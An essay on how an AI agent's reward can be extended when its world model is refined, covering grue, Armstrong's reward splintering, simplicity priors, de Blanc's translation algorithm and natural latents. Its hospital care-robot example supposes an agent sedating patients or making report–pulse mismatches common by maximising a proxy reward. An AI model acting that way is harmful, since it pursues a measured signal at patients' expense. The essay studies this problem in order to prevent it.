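Nelson Goodman made this point about prediction in 1955, using an invented colour word. Given some future time t, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

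Armstrong makes a parallel argument about rewards. Suppose the world of rubes and bleggs gains one more object, a perfect rube right down to the metal inside it. A reward that counts every red object extends the old reward, but so does one that counts every red object except the new one. Armstrong notes that the same problem arises if the training world runs for a few more seconds.

An agent that weighted all extensions equally would learn nothing from its record about the value of new objects. Suppose there are k new objects, each worth either 0 or 1. There are then 2ᵏ ways to extend the reward, and exactly half of them give any particular object a 1. The agent would therefore expect 0.5 from every new object, rube or blegg, however many old ones it had seen. To learn from its record, it has to favour some extensions in advance, but not necessarily the simple ones.

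### Armstrong's natural extensions

Armstrong calls an extension natural if it approximately agrees with the old reward on the old situations and can be described simply in terms of the new features. *Technical model refinement formalism*, an earlier version of the theory, gives the example of a reward for an object's momentum. If momentum still makes sense in the new model, rewarding momentum should be a natural extension. A refinement splinters the reward when there is no unique natural extension.

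"Approximately" relaxes the equation that defined an extension. For the gas tank, a penalty on ncT/V and a penalty on the force on the walls differ very slightly even when the gas is thin, so the strict equation would exclude one of them because of an error too small to matter.

*Reward splintering for AI design* turns the two conditions into a score for each candidate reward r:

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)).

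Here the misfit d measures how far r departs from the old reward R on the labelled data, and c is the complexity of r. Armstrong leaves the exact choice of both open. One option is to let c be the number of bits in the shortest description of r, multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, so that each extra bit halves the score. Pruss (2026) describes a similar way of setting priors in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*. One generates symbols of a language at random until an end-of-string symbol comes up, and discards any string that doesn't describe exactly one situation. The probability of a situation is then the probability that a surviving string describes it, which favours situations with short descriptions.

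The reward that leaves out one red object must specify which one, and picking out one object from a billion takes about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. If that object isn't in the labelled data, both rewards have zero misfit, so the reward with the exception scores about a billion times lower than the one without it.

The score also adds two quantities that have different units. Suppose r gets one labelled case wrong by 1 point but is two bits shorter than a rival that gets every case right. It loses 1 for misfit and gains 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 for brevity, so r scores better. If the designers had given the same rewards on a scale 100 times larger, the error would be 100 points and r would lose. The score therefore fails the wording test, because the designers' preferences are the same in both cases. One could fix this by estimating how noisy the labels are and setting d according to how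 improbable the observed labels would be if r were correct.

### The choice of description language

The standard measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. This length depends on the programming language, so a rule that is short in one language may be long in another.

The order of the care robot's rewards by simplicity can change in this way. r1 rewards a report of comfort, r2 rewards a calm body, and r3 requires both. Any two of the words "report", "calm" and "agree" are enough to describe all four situations, where "agree" means that the body and the report match. The table gives each reward's shortest description, counting each word or connective as one symbol. "Same as" means that both conditions hold or neither does.

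| Vocabulary | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| report, calm | report (1) | calm (1) | report and calm (3) |
| report, agree | report (1) | report same as agree (3) | report and agree (3) |
| calm, agree | calm same as agree (3) | calm (1) | calm and agree (3) |

The simplest reward is a tie between r1 and r2 in the first vocabulary, r1 in the second and r2 in the third.

Armstrong points out that much can depend on whether the agent records the temperature itself or how far the temperature is from normal. Suppose the ward was at 20 degrees throughout the old record, and write R for the old reward. One extension takes off a point for every degree away from 20. Another multiplies the reward by T/20, so that warmer is always better. With temperature T as the feature, the first is R − |T − 20| and the second is R × T/20, which is slightly shorter. With S = T − 20 as the feature, the first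 shrinks to R − |S| and the second grows to R × (S + 20)/20. An agent choosing between the two would overheat the ward if it recorded T and keep it at 20 degrees if it recorded S. (Ignoring temperature altogether would be simpler still, but nobody wants a ward at 50 degrees.)

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually reply with the invariance theorem. For any two universal programming languages L and M, there is a constant k such that

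|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ k for every x,

where K_L(x) is the complexity of x in L. To prove it, write an interpreter for L in M, which is a program that runs L programs. Put the interpreter in front of the shortest L program for x, and the result is an M program for x. So K_M(x) is at most K_L(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction.

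If k is 1,000 bits, the choice of language changes the complexity of a million-bit file by at most 0.1%. But the theorem is little help in comparing two short rewards. If r1 is three bits shorter than r2 in L, the theorem allows r1 to be anything from 2,003 bits shorter to 1,997 bits longer than r2 in M. k also has no upper limit across all pairs of languages. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone could design a language in which the favoured answer is the single character "0" and every rival is extremely long. We could rule that language out as unreasonable, but how to decide which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

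Prediction has another defence, because priors based on different languages almost surely converge as evidence accumulates, so the choice of language matters less and less. More data of the old kind doesn't help in this way with rewards, because r1 and r2 fit it equally well. If a three-bit advantage makes r1 eight times as probable as r2 at the start, r1 will still be eight times as probable after a billion more ordinary patients. We can check the emeralds by waiting until t and looking, but a mixed case can turn up on the ward without anyone learning its reward, unless somebody labels it.

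Perhaps the agent should measure simplicity in the language of the people who set the goal. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* describes how such a language might arise. People notice the features they need, so a cook distinguishes boning knives from filleting knives while other people call both "kitchen knives". They then use these features to describe anything new, and the stranger it is, the more caveats they have to add. Since people form these features around what matters to them, a measure of simplicity based on them is arguably more relevant than one based on an arbitrary programming language.

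What counts as simple still varies from person to person. In the essay's example, a music fan and a prisoner have very different concepts. On a hospital ward, an anaesthetist may have a short word for something that takes the patient a paragraph to explain. People also tend to form features only for things they can do something about. Everyone's life depends on the sun not becoming a red giant tomorrow, but most people don't need a concept for that event because they couldn't prevent it. A capable agent may be able to change things that nobody could change before, and people are unlikely to have short words for those things.

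### Extending a reward in steps

Even in a fixed language, the extended reward can depend on the sequence of refinements, because natural extension is not transitive. If R′ exactly extends R and R″ exactly extends R′, then R″ exactly extends R, but the same does not always hold for natural extensions.

Armstrong's agent, which leaves training before it learns to see shape, has only one natural way to extend its reward at each step, "count the red objects". But an agent that goes directly from the training model to the final one finds two extensions, "red" and "cube", which are equally short and fit the training data equally well. The intermediate step determines which extension the agent adopts without adding any information about what the designers wanted.

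Approximate agreement isn't transitive. If each of a hundred refinements may change a reward by 0.01, a reward of 1 can fall to 0 without any single step looking unnatural.

Armstrong's remedy of always extending from the original training model stops this drift. It can also warn the agent that conditions now differ from those in training. Suppose the agent discovers that every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium, but that many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. By going back to the training model, the agent can see that its reward might have been for palladium. It has detected a problem with a feature that neither it nor its trainers noticed during training, though it still doesn't know which reward to use.

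### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In 2017 Armstrong and Mindermann examined simplicity in a related problem, inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Earlier methods mostly assumed that people act rationally apart from random errors. People also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could infer the mistakes and the preferences together.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further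 observation can't help.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. One might hope that a preference for simplicity would exclude such contrived explanations, but it does not exclude these three:

- a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward, paired with a reward that is always 0;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else;
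- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward.

Running the planner on the reward in the simplest pair compatible with the behaviour produces π, and a short extra program turns π into any of the three pairs above. In any language that can express these operations briefly, each contrived pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

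The same method reverses a sensible explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R, and its description is longer by only a couple of minus signs. Suppose a patient rings for painkillers whenever they are in pain. They may want less pain and be good at reducing it, or want more pain and be consistently bad at increasing it, and the two explanations are almost equally simple.

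Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is usually more complex than the contrived ones. A full account of somebody's irrationality has to quantify it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

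One objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might work by running something like their real planner on something like their real reward. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the contrived ones, which would weaken the conjecture. But the reversed pair would be about as short too, so simplicity still wouldn't select the right one. Studying how a brain reaches its decisions, as well as the resulting behaviour, might distinguish seeking a reward from avoiding it, but someone would still have to say which processes in the brain count as the reward.

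Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They infer that people already share some of them, since people often agree about each other's motives.

Extending a known reward is easier in one respect, because the old record rules out the reversed reward. But the difficulty returns if designers try to settle the mixed cases by watching nurses. A nurse who sedates a restless patient may care most about keeping the body calm, or may care about the patient's own report but be too tired to wait for it.

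### Entrenchment and natural properties

Goodman did not think simplicity could solve the puzzle about grue. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the more complicated notion, because it means "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise". Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, the idea that we make predictions with "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, observe that this gives us a short list of acceptable words but no reason to think they match the structure of the world.

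Entrenchment is not much help with a refined model, since a newly discovered feature has no track record. It favors old concepts over new ones simply because the old ones have been around longer. By that standard, doctors should have kept defining death as a stopped heart after surgeons learned to restart hearts.

Which concepts become entrenched also depends on where people live. *Green emeralds grue diamonds* describes a planet with several green suns and a blue one. Its diamonds glow green when only the green suns are up, and blue when the blue sun is up. The inhabitants call this "grue", and use the word as easily as we use "white".

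In 1983 David Lewis proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others, regardless of anyone's habits. According to *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, he had previously thought that set theory supplied the only theory of properties anyone could need, which would make any collection of things as good a property as any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* suggests "arbitrary" as a better opposite of "natural" here than "artificial". If Lewis is right, there is a privileged language for measuring complexity, whose basic words stand for the most natural properties.

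In work from 2001, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* summarises, Lewis described two things that make a property less natural: spread, the greatest dissimilarity between any two instances, and scatter, the way non-instances lie among the instances. "Red except for that one object" has more scatter than "red", because the excluded object lies among red ones. Lewis denied that spread and scatter fully account for naturalness.

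Pruss (2021) objects that defining naturalness by simplicity in fundamental physics can make the wrong properties natural. Call an object "eblack" if it emits no visible light and "ewhite" if it emits white light. Both are easier to define in fundamental physics than "green", which depends on how a surface reflects light under normal conditions. Now call an object "eblite" if it exists wholly before 2100 and is eblack, or exists wholly after 2100 and is ewhite. This is as contrived as "grue", but its definition in physics is shorter than that of "green". If naturalness explained why "green" is better for prediction than "grue", "eblite" should be better than "green".

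Rewards raise a further problem for Lewis's standard. A patient's heart rate is probably much easier to define in physical terms than the act of telling a nurse that one feels comfortable. Measuring simplicity in the language of physics would therefore tend to favour r2, and so the sedative, regardless of what patients need.

Perhaps the right standard is psychological. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, represents concepts as regions in a space where similar things lie close together. On his account, a natural concept has to be convex, which means that anything between two of its members is also a member. Green is a convex region of colour space, but grue isn't convex once time is added as a dimension, because its region switches from green to blue at t. In a space with one axis for reported comfort and another for bodily calm, r1, r2 and r3 all reward convex regions. A reward that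 requires only one of the two signs, no matter which, covers an L-shaped region, which isn't convex. So convexity rules out that reward but gives no reason to prefer any one of the other three.

Scholz and Vosgerau argue that Gärdenfors's approach solves only one of two problems. It cuts an enormous number of possible concepts down to a manageable few, but it doesn't ensure that those few correspond to anything real. "Orc" and "wizard" would probably pass. Gärdenfors himself raised the worry that people could pick a space in which their favourite properties come out natural, and replied that evolution keeps our concepts in line with reality. Scholz and Vosgerau answer that evolution responds only to the parts of reality that affect survival. They propose adding a requirement that we learn concepts by interacting with the world, with scientific measurement as the most reliable way of doing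 so. (Research on natural latents, hidden variables that translate between different models of the same data, looks for a mathematical standard instead.)

Their objection is weaker when the concepts are used to state goals. A hospital needs a concept of "comfort" that covers what patients and staff care about, even if it doesn't mark a division in nature. More accurate measurement wouldn't guarantee that coverage either.

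### Describing and valuing

A distinction belongs in a world model if it improves predictions, but that doesn't show that it should affect the reward. Armstrong notes that even for description, the best categories depend on the subject. Nationality is more useful than eye colour for explaining history, but less useful in genetics.

Anterograde amnesia, for example, is a very useful category for predicting whether a patient will remember tomorrow's appointment, but that doesn't settle whether the happiness of people with it should count. Armstrong's instinct is to count their happiness but exclude a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever. This instinct can't come from a preference for the shortest rule, because "count anything that reports being happy" is shorter and would include the program.

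A distinction can also matter a great deal even if it helps us predict very little. Suppose two patients receive the same sedative and sleep equally well, but only one of them agreed to it. Knowing which one consented may barely help us predict their heart rates that night, but most people would say consent makes a large moral difference.

Designers still have reasons to want a simple extension. *Reward splintering as reverse of interpretability* expresses the wish that if an algorithm must depart from a designer's simple picture of what it should do, it should do so with as little complexity, distortion or manipulation as possible. Designers can more easily check and correct a reward they understand. This advantage matters to them, but it applies equally to r1 and r2 when both are one word long.

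Armstrong also counts simplicity among people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about how to extend their other preferences. Other meta-preferences include consistency, respect for the individual, conservatism and analogy with other values. On this view, simplicity matters because people value it, and they may accept a longer rule when respect for a patient requires it.

A commenter on Armstrong's work gave a case in which the longer rule is clearly right. The manager of a factory that sorts rubes and bleggs keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave both alone, which requires an exception for one particular rube. In a world with a billion rubes, that exception would lower the rule's score by a factor of about a billion. If the robot's model had a feature for "on display", the exception would take only a few symbols, but so would an exception for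 everything on the left-hand shelf. The robot would need to know why people put things in display cases to prefer the first exception to the second.

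## Matching the structure of the old and new models

Simplicity rules compare the candidate rewards, but one can also compare the old and new world models. If a new situation behaves just like some old one, with the same sensor readings and the same results from every action, it seems reasonable to give it the same reward. In 2011 de Blanc turned this idea into an algorithm, and more recent work proves when certain concepts must carry over to a new model.

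### De Blanc's translation algorithm

De Blanc works with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. Both the move and the reading can be partly random, so the model is a set of probability tables. Each action x has a table Tˣ, whose columns give the chances of moving from each state to every other, and a table A gives the chances of each reading in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models must have the same actions and possible readings.

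The algorithm looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. This map can be stochastic, meaning that it may send a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new utility of a state s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U₀(t), summed over the old states t.

If φ sends each new state to a single old one, this is the pullback.

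De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, as the wording test also requires. If the models have identical structures, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if the structures are nearly identical, φ should approximate this pairing. He includes the last requirement because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

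To measure how well a map meets these requirements, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (it needn't be a true inverse), and checks how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict a step in the new model by way of the old one, translate the current state with φ, apply the old model's table for the action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The prediction should be close to the new model's own. For sensor readings, it is enough to translate the state and look up what the old model expects. The algorithm then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

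Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two tables. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms that makes the table sizes incompatible. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

### The corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function assigns 1 to that place and 0 to the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

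Most people would say that the agent should still go to the right end, even though the corridor is longer than it thought. De Blanc allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stop one step short, because that is the fourth place from the left, which was the goal before.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps until no small change helped. It found several of these local optima, which may not be the best maps overall. The map below is the best result from ten runs. The last column adds a different goal, that of standing in the third of the four old places, and applies the same map to it.

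| New place | Old place it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as expected, largely because new place 5 produces the sensor reading "right end", which the old model allows only in old place 4.

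The middle place has no good counterpart, so the map divides it almost evenly between its two nearest candidates. One step right from the middle leads to place 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds well for the two ends, but the middle place is recovered with a probability of only 0.276.

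The goal in the last column shows that the algorithm ignores why somebody wanted to be at old place 3. That place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the middle is two steps from the left end, and place 4 is one step from the right end. The map gives full utility to place 4, which suits somebody who wanted to be near a door on the right, but somebody who wanted to be two steps from a lamp on the left should go to the middle. Both people would have written down the same old model and utility function, so the algorithm has to give them the same answer.

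The choice of sensors can determine the care robot's reward in a similar way. Suppose the robot's only reading is a form on which patients tick "comfortable", and its new model infers bodily calm from how patients do later. A patient who ticks the box with a racing pulse produces a reading that the old model allows only for comfortable patients. Mapping this patient entirely to "not comfortable" would make a sensor term infinite, so the algorithm favours "comfortable" and the robot ends up with a reward close to r1, the reward for reported comfort. If the robot had a heart monitor instead of the form, it would end up with a reward close to r2, the reward for a calm body. The robot's goal would then depend on the hospital's choice of equipment, which is hard to defend under the relevance test.

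The averaging formula also has a drawback. An average of old utilities can't be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. If the old model's states ranged from "in distress" to "at ease", and the robot then discovered a way to cure the patient, it couldn't value the cure more than "at ease".

In a forum discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The sum compares the models in both directions, which partly answers the question. But it counts every state once, so describing one place as two identical places would double that place's influence on the map. Another commenter thought it was premature to look for algorithms when so many philosophical problems remained.

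De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc, noted that it would take too much computation for large models, and said that he wanted only to start discussion of the subject. The problems he left open include what to do when the agent's sensors change and how people handle changes in their own models of the world.

### Natural latents

De Blanc's algorithm produces the best translation it can find, even if it is a poor one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a good translation must exist. They study latent variables, the hidden quantities used in a model to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die. Two models can make the same predictions with very different latents.

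Suppose Alice and Bob have different models but agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. In each model, some latent fully explains the connection between the two. Alice doesn't know what Bob's latent is. She wants to be sure that anyone who knew its value could work out the value of hers, Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly when Λ satisfies two conditions:

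- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to find Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is temperature. You can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any reasonably large chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, learning the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about the state of a distant chunk.

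The conditions are easy to check in a smaller example. A machine picks red or blue at random and prints two cards in that colour. It then adds an independently chosen random digit to each card. X₁ is the colour and digit of the first card, and X₂ is the colour and digit of the second.

| Variable | Explains the connection between the cards? | Readable from either card alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes |
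| Colour and first card's digit | yes | no |
| First card's digit | no | no |
| A constant | no | yes |

Only colour passes both tests. If Bob explains the cards by both their colour and the first digit, his latent contains more information than Alice's, but she can still get the colour from it.

To prove the exact case, suppose that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent and still always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines their common value, Λ.

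The other half of the result is that no weaker conditions would suffice without further assumptions about Bob. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. For the same reason, he could use all of X₂. If Alice's latent has to be recoverable from whatever Bob uses, it has to be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

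Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The second median nearly always matches the first, and someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. It follows from the theorem that someone who knew only the coin's bias would have, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

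Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read off both observables and accounts for the whole connection between them. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent exists approximately, one of the stricter kind described here does too. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy describe finding a fatal flaw in the published proof after about 20 hours of work on it. A new proof came a year later, according to a note at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The translation theorem does not depend on the conjecture.

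### Goals defined on natural latents

Suppose Alice's reward is a function of a natural latent, R = g(Λ). Bob's latent determines Λ through some function h, so

R = g(h(Bob's latent)).

If the reward is 1 for red cards and 0 for blue ones, every model that satisfies the assumptions can compute it. There is only one way to carry the reward over to the situations that Alice and Bob both consider possible, so no selection principle is needed.

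Suppose the reward is 1 when the first card has a 7. Bob may explain the cards by colour alone, and then nothing in his latent corresponds to Alice's goal. He could still look at the card, but only because the digit is observable. The theorem doesn't show that such goals are always lost. Bob might happen to track the digit, but Alice can't count on it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will carry over into theories that nobody has thought of yet. A designer who hasn't yet stated a goal could use the same check on a concept before putting it in a reward. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find out which part of the new model contains the latent.

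The care robot example shows a limit of the guarantee. The two observables are the patient's report and the patient's pulse, which always agreed in the old record. Either one reveals whether the patient is comfortable, and once that is known, neither gives any more information about the other. "Comfortable" is therefore an exact natural latent, and a reward for it translates into any model that assigns the same probabilities to reports and pulses.

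The robot's new model assigns different probabilities from the old one. It allows for patients who report comfort but have a racing pulse, and for them f₁(report) and f₂(pulse) give different answers. Using f₁ gives r1, and using f₂ gives r2. The translation was safe in the old model because the report and the pulse were redundant ways to read the same variable. In the new model they can disagree, so r1 and r2 are rival extensions of the old reward.

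The approximate theorem does not help if the agent can act on the difference. Suppose one patient in a thousand is a mixed case, with both kinds equally common, and half of all patients report comfort. Knowing the pulse then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the report, so the two are nearly interchangeable by the theorem's measure. But this figure holds only while mixed cases stay rare, and a robot that maximised r1 might make them common.

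In the discussion under *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a defender of the theory answers a similar worry by pointing out that the two models only have to agree about some parts of the world. They can be trained on different data and disagree about everything else. This is a fair reply. When physicists replaced the ideal gas law, predictions for low-density gases hardly changed, so a goal about the temperature of such a gas would have survived.

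Using this reply on the ward requires two observables that continue to agree. A patient's reports at noon and 12:05 would probably work, and the natural latent between them is reported comfort, which gives r1. Two pulse readings taken five minutes apart would work equally well, and they give r2. The designers can therefore get a guaranteed translation for either reward, but only after choosing which observables to define it on.

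### Keeping the old choices

A less formal proposal constrains the agent's decisions instead of its concepts. In a series of blog posts from 2015, the mathematician Sarah Constantin describes an agent whose world model is a network of concepts, each with a value attached. *Extension & Universality* considers what should happen when the agent adds concepts to the network. The function that computes values should give the old concepts the same values as before, just as classical mechanics should still hold at ordinary scales after the agent learns that physics works differently at very small ones. Constantin suggests that an agent should want to change its ontology only in ways that keep its best choices the same when the changes are projected back onto the old ontology.

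Her example is a statistical model that predicts students' SAT scores from facts about their background. Its aim is to minimize the sum of squared errors. If adding a variable lowers that sum, accepting the upgrade serves the old model's aim. But if the upgrade also changes the aim, for instance to minimizing the sum of squared errors plus the new variable's coefficient, the new model might do well by the new aim while doing worse than the old model by the original one.

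Keeping the aim fixed is easy in this case because "squared error" means the same thing however many variables the model has. "At ease" has no such fixed meaning once it splits into awake and sedated. In the old hospital model, sedating a distressed patient was the best option. Of the pairs of values considered earlier for awake and sedated patients, (11, 1) and (12, −8) both make conversation the best option, so Constantin's test rejects them. It accepts (10, 10), the pullback, but also (9, 19), which values sedation above being awake and at ease. The test preserves the old decision, even though that decision may have depended on the old model not distinguishing awake from sedated patients.

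When none of the new situations corresponds to an old one, the test is instead too permissive. It accepts the rewards r1, r2 and r3 because all three recommend the same choices among the old situations.

Constantin says that the proposal still needs to be made precise and that it "smells like Hahn-Banach". The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that a linear function that stays within a certain bound on part of a space can be extended to the whole space without breaking the bound, but there may be many such extensions. Suppose the old reward is x, the amount of a single feature, and the new model adds a second feature y. If the size of a situation is |x| + |y|, the reward x + by never exceeds that size as long as b lies between −1 and 1, so a unit of the new feature could raise the reward as much as a unit of the old one, lower it by as much, or have any effect in between. If size is √(x² + y²)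 instead, only b = 0 works, and the new feature has no effect on the reward. The range of possible extensions therefore depends on how size is measured, which the old reward doesn't determine.

### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is openly a claim about what one should value, and uses no mathematics. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* asks the reader to imagine a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining bouncing particles gives them no warm feelings, and some conclude that heat was never real and that the universe contains nothing they valued. Yudkowsky recommends that they keep valuing heat, which turned out to be made of parts. More generally, he argues that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X.

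This is close to the pullback, but Yudkowsky gives a reason for it. Physics showed only that heat consists of moving particles, not that heat doesn't exist. Concluding that moving particles are worthless requires a further premise that science didn't supply, such as that only basic ingredients of the universe can have value, so discarding the old value is also a choice.

Yudkowsky compares three agents. The first is confused about heat and wants to resolve the confusion, the second has stopped caring about warmth, and the third values particle motion as it used to value warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so the first can't choose between them on consistency alone. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the intuitions the confused agent already has, and argues that few people in that position would want to end up valuing nothing. He grants that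 parts of this reasoning could be called circular, particularly where the word "should" itself needs rescuing, but prefers to call it self-consistent.

That is a reasonable place to stop for a person deciding what to do with their own values. It passes the relevance test better than de Blanc's sum because it is based on what the person cares about. It is less convincing for a robot, which has the hospital's reward function but not the intuitions behind it.

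The default also doesn't settle the difficult cases. Suppose the species had used "warmth" for both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers. Yudkowsky says that both might inherit the value, or that learning how different they are might change how people feel about them. He calls this a more complicated rescue, in which it isn't obvious what should inherit the old value. The split between awake and sedated patients is the same kind of case.

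One of Yudkowsky's examples counts against structural matching altogether. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had an explicit theory that caloric made warm things good. When they learn that there is no caloric, they could look for whatever in the new physics most resembles it, perhaps electricity, and value that. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better to start again from the feelings about warmth that came before the theory. An algorithm that receives only the caloric model and its utility function can't do this, because neither contains a record of why people wanted caloric.

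He doesn't recommend going back in every case. Someone who believes in private property might learn that objects are made of atoms and apply the old theory to collections of atoms, since the theory never relied on a mistake about physics. He leaves open which explicit theories to keep and which to take apart.

### States that predict alike but matter differently

Suppose the ward's old model has a single state for patients under anaesthetic, and the new model distinguishes two drugs, one that prevents pain and one that paralyses patients while they feel the whole operation, then erases their memory of it. With either drug, the monitors show the same readings, and patients recover equally fast and give the same reports afterwards. De Blanc's algorithm would map both states to "under anaesthetic" and give them the same utility, which most patients would object to.

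This is because every term in the formula is built from probabilities. The old utilities are used only after φ has been found, so two people who want completely different things get the same map. Natural latents don't depend on utilities either, since mediation and redundancy are conditions on probabilities alone. This helps both methods on the circularity test, because nobody can use the utilities to build in a favoured answer. But it also means that a distinction can affect the result only to the extent that it affects predictions.

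The example is somewhat contrived, as a defender could point out. The two drugs have different labels, and a brain scan would probably show a difference between the patients. Most differences that people care about leave some trace, which a model with enough observables would include. The new model would then distinguish the two drugs, but that would not determine how bad the second one is.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests a more modest role for the theory. People's values take as inputs concepts from their own world models, such as friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime. An AI acting on those values needs to find the same concepts in its own model, and natural latents could help it do so. On this account, the theory is used only to translate concepts between models, and the values still come from people, so the objection about the drugs does not apply.

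This approach requires the things people value to be natural latents, or to be built from them. According to the post, everyday concepts will probably need more complicated structures, made of several latents that satisfy different conditions, and the work on these structures is unfinished. Some valued things seem unlikely to fit. For example, a patient may care a great deal about a promise they made to someone who has since died. If nobody else knew of the promise, the only trace of it is in the patient's memory, so it fails the redundancy condition.

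In *What's a good ontology?* (2015), Constantin argues that how good a concept is depends on a goal. Researchers in image recognition, for example, use competing measures of how similar two pictures are, and can say which is best only after agreeing on a task. Given a goal, it is a matter of fact which concepts serve it well. But goals are themselves stated in some ontology. Nobody can prioritize civil rights, for instance, without the concept of a right. Constantin concludes that one has to build an ontology iteratively, judging each change by one's present values. This is a sensible procedure for a person, but present values offer little guidance about a newly noticed distinction.

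### Scale and training data

Wentworth and Lorell are optimistic that different minds will often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word could refer to. Researchers have found structures in neural networks that seem to represent concepts people recognise, and have had success merging parts of different networks. Wentworth and Lorell also give theoretical reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains the connection between two observables, so a system with limited capacity will often have a use for it.

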